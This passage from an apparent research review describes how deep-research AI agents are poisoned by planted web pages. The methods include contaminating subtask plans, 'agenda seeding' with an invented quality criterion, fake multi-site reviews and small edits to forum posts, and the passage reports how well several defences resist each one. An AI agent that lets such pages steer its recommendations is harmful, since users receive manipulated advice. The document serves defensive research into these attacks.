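| Prescriptive | 5 | Buyers should insist on a service contract |
| Evaluative | 6 | The first supplier's warranty is better than the second's |
| Causal | 7 | Frequent defrosting wears out the compressor |
| Framing | 8 | Choosing a heat pump is mainly a question of reliability |

The score, called PRISM, is the contaminated share of the total weight:

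$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_c x_c w_c}{\sum_c w_c}$

where $w_c$ is the weight of claim $c$, and $x_c$ is 1 if the claim matches a planted one and 0 if it doesn't. If a report has 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, the total weight is 160. Three contaminated factual claims give a score of 12/160, or 7.5%, while three contaminated framing claims give 24/160, or 15%.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them against what readers believe after reading a report. Other weightings changed the size of the scores but not the main patterns. In 94.7% of 300 cases, human annotators agreed with the model on whether a claim was contaminated.

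With five planted documents, the score averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions. About a quarter of the reports' weighted content therefore matched the planted account, which doesn't mean that a quarter of the reports reached the attacker's conclusion. Scores ranged from 14.2% for comparisons of methods to 35.1% for forecasts. Pan and colleagues think a structured comparison is harder to redirect, which is mildly reassuring for the heat-pump user. They call their results an upper bound because the simulation left out site reputation, page age and spam filtering.

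### The plan matters more than the pages

To find out how the contamination spread, the researchers saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reran the searches with each list held fixed and varied only the number of planted documents available. These are the average PRISM scores:

| Subtask list taken from | One planted document in the searches | Five planted documents in the searches |
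|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra planted documents made no difference, because the subtasks rarely led to searches that would find them. Changing the list raised the score by 8.7 points even when the searches could find only one planted document. The 29.5% cell repeats the conditions of the main experiment, which gave 26.4%, so a three-point difference between runs means little, but the effect of the subtask list is well above that.

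More rounds of research made the contamination harder to see. With three planted documents, the overall score stayed between 13% and 16% however many rounds the agent ran, but the planted account appeared mostly as framing in shallow runs and more often as fact in deeper ones. One shallow report on industrial policy presented the planted ideas as recent theories that challenged the notion of a neutral market, while a deeper report on the same question stated them as established mechanisms and measurements. Each round of summarising can remove the words that mark a claim as somebody's theory, which gives readers less reason to doubt it.

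### Restating the question whenever the agent plans

Most of the damage comes from changes to the agent's plan, so Pan and colleagues built their defence into the planning steps. The software saves the user's original question and adds it to the prompt when the agent turns retrieved evidence into subtasks, and again when it extracts findings and proposes the next round of questions. A planted page could change the direction of the search at either point.

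On ten of the questions, this defence cut the average PRISM score from 38.5% to 18.3%. The next best defence, retrieving more documents, cut it to 23.9%. In one run about commercial nuclear fusion, the planted documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that a rival method was taking over. The share of contaminated subtasks fell from 77% to 32% with the defence.

The reports also became more useful, with their score on DeepResearch Bench's quality measure rising from 0.5000 to 0.6173. The starting score of exactly one half suggests that the undefended reports served as the reference, in which case the judge rated the defended reports about 61% higher. Restating the question may not explain the whole improvement, because the new prompt also asked for questions that covered different periods, places, mechanisms and contrasts. Pan and colleagues didn't test that request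 separately.

The defence also lowered contamination in two other open-source agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% in Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% in DeerFlow, though results varied widely between questions. But planted documents can still reach the agent and the report. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the defence largely ineffective by wording these documents to match the original question closely.

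### A new criterion

An attacker can also stay on the subject and change how the agent judges it. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding, and it outdid prompt injection in their sandboxed runs. They invented five products in each of 20 real categories, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes, and scored them on four ordinary criteria. In each category, one product led on three criteria and was the right answer, but the attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best.

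The attacker had three pages on three sites. The first was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream reviews and never mentioned the attacker's product. It added one passage about a measure that the attacker had made up and presented as something reviewers overlooked. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, showed the attacker's product far ahead on that measure.

For comparison, the researchers also tried three pages that simply praised the product, with and without a planted instruction to AI systems. The agents ran three rounds of searching over a collection with either 18 or 6 ordinary pages per category. Each row below covers 100 runs per collection. The figures are the percentages of reports that ranked each product first:

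| Planted pages | Attacker's product (18 pages) | Right product (18 pages) | Attacker's product (6 pages) | Right product (6 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Praise | 0 | 98 | 6 | 93 |
| Praise and an instruction | 5 | 94 | 1 | 98 |
| A new criterion | 16 | 80 | 28 | 64 |

The agents read the praise in every run and cited it in nearly all, but most other pages contradicted it. None of the ordinary pages mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. The attack worked better when there were fewer ordinary pages, so research on obscure subjects is probably at greater risk.

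Models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the invented criterion. With 6 ordinary pages per category, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the criterion in every report but seldom based its ranking on it.

The feedback loop helped the attack but wasn't essential. In the larger collection, agents first reached the pages about the invented measure through a follow-up search in 53% of runs and in the first round in 40%. Limiting Qwen and DeepSeek to one round cut the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2%, though the study had too few runs to rule out chance.

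These numbers don't measure success rates against commercial products, because a model wrote all the pages, the search engine was a simple keyword ranker, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

### Why a relevant criterion is hard to filter out

Luo and colleagues tried a defence based on Pan and colleagues' idea. Their software measures how similar each follow-up query is to the question and drops the least similar ones, rather than restating the question. This reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product came first just as often as before.

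One reason is that the agents had often found the planted pages in the first round. The other is that a query about the invented measure of quality looks like a sensible part of a product comparison. The filter dropped 39.2% of the queries about this measure and 9.1% of the queries in runs without an attack, and a stricter threshold would have dropped more of both.

Restating the question would probably fail for the same reason, though this experiment didn't test that. If the heat-pump agent rereads "compare these three suppliers" just before planning, a subquestion about defrost fatigue still seems relevant. Restating the question can keep the agent from drifting into another subject, but it doesn't specify which criteria count.

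Two other defences had some effect. One was a verification prompt, which told the agent to cross-check sources, to distrust measures that only a few sources reported, and to rely on independently confirmed claims. The other, provenance tagging, keeps track of where the idea for a search came from:

1. The software looks for a named concept in each follow-up query, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase.
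2. If only one of the sites read so far has mentioned the concept, the software tags the query.
3. Pages that the agent first finds through that query carry the tag into its notes and the writing stage.
4. The agent has instructions not to let a criterion decide the conclusion if only tagged pages support it.

Every page found by searching for "defrost fatigue" will mention defrost fatigue, so finding three such pages does not show that anyone else considers it important.

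These are the results for Qwen and DeepSeek, in percent, with 160 runs in each cell. In the last column, the attacker had replaced the technical explainer with a second buying guide on another site:

| Defence | Right product first, no attack | Right product first, under attack | Attacker's product first | Attacker's product first, two guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73.1 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
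| Similarity filter | 100 | 75.0 | 20.0 | – |
| Verification prompt | 86.2 | 66.2 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Provenance tagging | 100 | 78.1 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The verification prompt more than halved the attack's success, but mostly by making agents reluctant to choose. Agents named no winner in 22.5% of reports under attack and in 12.5% of reports without an attack. A user whose search results had not been manipulated would lose a correct recommendation about one time in seven.

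Provenance tagging left every correct recommendation in place when there was no attack, and it increased token use by only about 1%. But it applied in just 21.2% of attacked runs, because the agent often came across the invented measure without a search that depended on a single site. The second buying guide made tagging almost completely ineffective, because two sites then mentioned the measure before the agent searched for it.

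### Planted agreement and edited pages

The number of sites that make a claim is weak evidence that they are independent, and agents have trouble recognizing planted agreement. In March 2026, television investigators in China invented a fitness tracker and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and reports tests of ten agents on 120 shopping questions. The tests varied only how convincing the planted pages looked, keeping the fake brand, the false claim and the number of pages the same.

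With a prompt that warned the agents about poisoned pages, the share of runs that ended in a recommendation of the fake brand was:

- 28.6% when the pages simply asserted the claim
- 36.3% when they worked it into an ordinary guide or review
- 38.6% when they backed it with supposed ratings, certificates and reports

These rates cover only runs in which the agent encountered the fake brand. With the warning, agents obtained new evidence from an unplanted source in about 17% of runs at every level, compared with about 2% without it, so the better-supported pages didn't succeed by discouraging checks. Most runs included no successful check. In the few that did, checking seemed to change the recommendation less often when the fake evidence was stronger. The warning also raised token use by an average of 24.5% and made all ten agents' answers somewhat less useful.

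Bi and colleagues tested extended reasoning on two models, and it helped both. With the warning in place, it lowered Kimi-K3's rate from 30.1% to 21.3% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.3% to 23.5%. Luo and colleagues' models might also have resisted the invented criterion better with reasoning turned on.

WARP, the study in which one edited page reached most research runs on its subject, also measured what the edit did to the reports. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added about 13 words to the search excerpt of a page that anyone could edit or comment on, often a Reddit thread. They simulated the edit and changed nothing on the live web. Across three open-source agents, the final reports cited the page in 34–61% of runs and named the attacker's invented product or service in 22–37%. (The paper's headline range of 38–51%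 counts only runs that received the edited text.)

A filter for odd-looking text would have made matters worse, since the planted sentences read more smoothly than real forum posts. Blocking eight sites that host users' posts stopped the attack on one agent and lowered its quality scores only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The scores may not reflect what the reports lost, though. Heat-pump owners, for example, describe in forum threads what happened in their third winter, and few other sources cover that. Commercial agents also differ in how much they rely on sites that host users' posts, which accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's.

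### One bad result, and true evidence for another question

A single unreliable page can sometimes steer an agent's answer. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the training method of the same name) tested 17 models on 300 cases, inserting one unreliable website into the agent's first search and leaving later searches alone. The highest rate of unsafe answers was 90.5%, from GPT-4.1-mini in a simple system that searched once and then answered. That figure is weak evidence about deep research agents, which can search again and compare sources, and some of the cases included planted instructions. Misinformation that was hard to verify did the most harm, and prompts reminding the model to be careful gave little protection.

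Accurate evidence can mislead an agent when it answers a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed one condition in each of a set of benchmark questions so that the answer changed. They then added accurate pages about the altered question to the search results and asked the original question. For the heat pumps, this would be like finding the correct warranty for a supplier's 8-kilowatt unit when the user had asked about the 12-kilowatt one.

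The added pages lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, 17.3 points, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same benchmark. In a sample of 100 runs for each model, excerpts from the added pages appeared in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. On another benchmark, the pages helped Gemini, which used them as clues. Fact-checking can't remove pages like these because they contain nothing false, so the agent has to compare each page with the exact conditions in the brief.

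### Fixing the criteria in advance

Agenda seeding works by adding a criterion, so a user could close the list before the first search. The argument that follows is reasoning and not a test result. The original heat-pump brief asks for a comparison without saying what should decide it. Suppose the user added this:

*Rank the suppliers on price, efficiency, warranty and delivery time. Report any other criterion separately, and don't let it change the ranking.*

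A small calculation shows what this prevents. Suppose that on the user's four criteria the first supplier averages 8.0 out of 10 and the third supplier 6.5. A planted page then introduces defrost fatigue, on which the first scores 3 and the third 9.5. If the agent gives the new criterion a weight $w$ and the old average the rest, the totals are

$8.0(1 - w) + 3w = 8.0 - 5w$

$6.5(1 - w) + 9.5w = 6.5 + 3w$

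The user's sentence sets $w$ to zero, but the third supplier wins when $8w > 1.5$, or when $w$ is above about 19%. An agent that treated defrost fatigue as one of five equal criteria would give it a weight of 20% and reverse the ranking, even if all its facts about price, efficiency, warranty and delivery were correct.

The instruction still works only if the agent follows it. A program written before the search, as in CaMeL, could enforce it by ranking the suppliers on those four criteria alone. The prices would come from the user's list, but web pages could still supply false values for the other three criteria.

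Precise definitions in the brief would further limit how much a page can steer the research. If the brief defines efficiency as the seasonal figure for the 12-kilowatt unit under the current standard, the agent can check whether a page's figure, though true, is for the 8-kilowatt unit instead. A user who doesn't know which criteria to choose could ask the agent to propose some before it searches, as Sharma and Suchdev suggested.

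The existing experiments offer only indirect support. DeepSeek's reports show that a model can mention a new criterion without letting it decide the ranking, and comparisons were the least contaminated kind of report in Pan and colleagues' tests. In the closest test of the instruction itself, from *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported. The share of runs that gave the answer to the altered question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. This test is still indirect because the prompt protected the conditions of a factual question rather than a user's criteria for a recommendation.

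A closed list also has a drawback, because research sometimes turns up a criterion the user should have included. If the agent learns that one supplier is about to withdraw its model, the user will want to know before buying. The report could put this finding in a separate section, name its source, and show how the ranking would change if the user decided it mattered.
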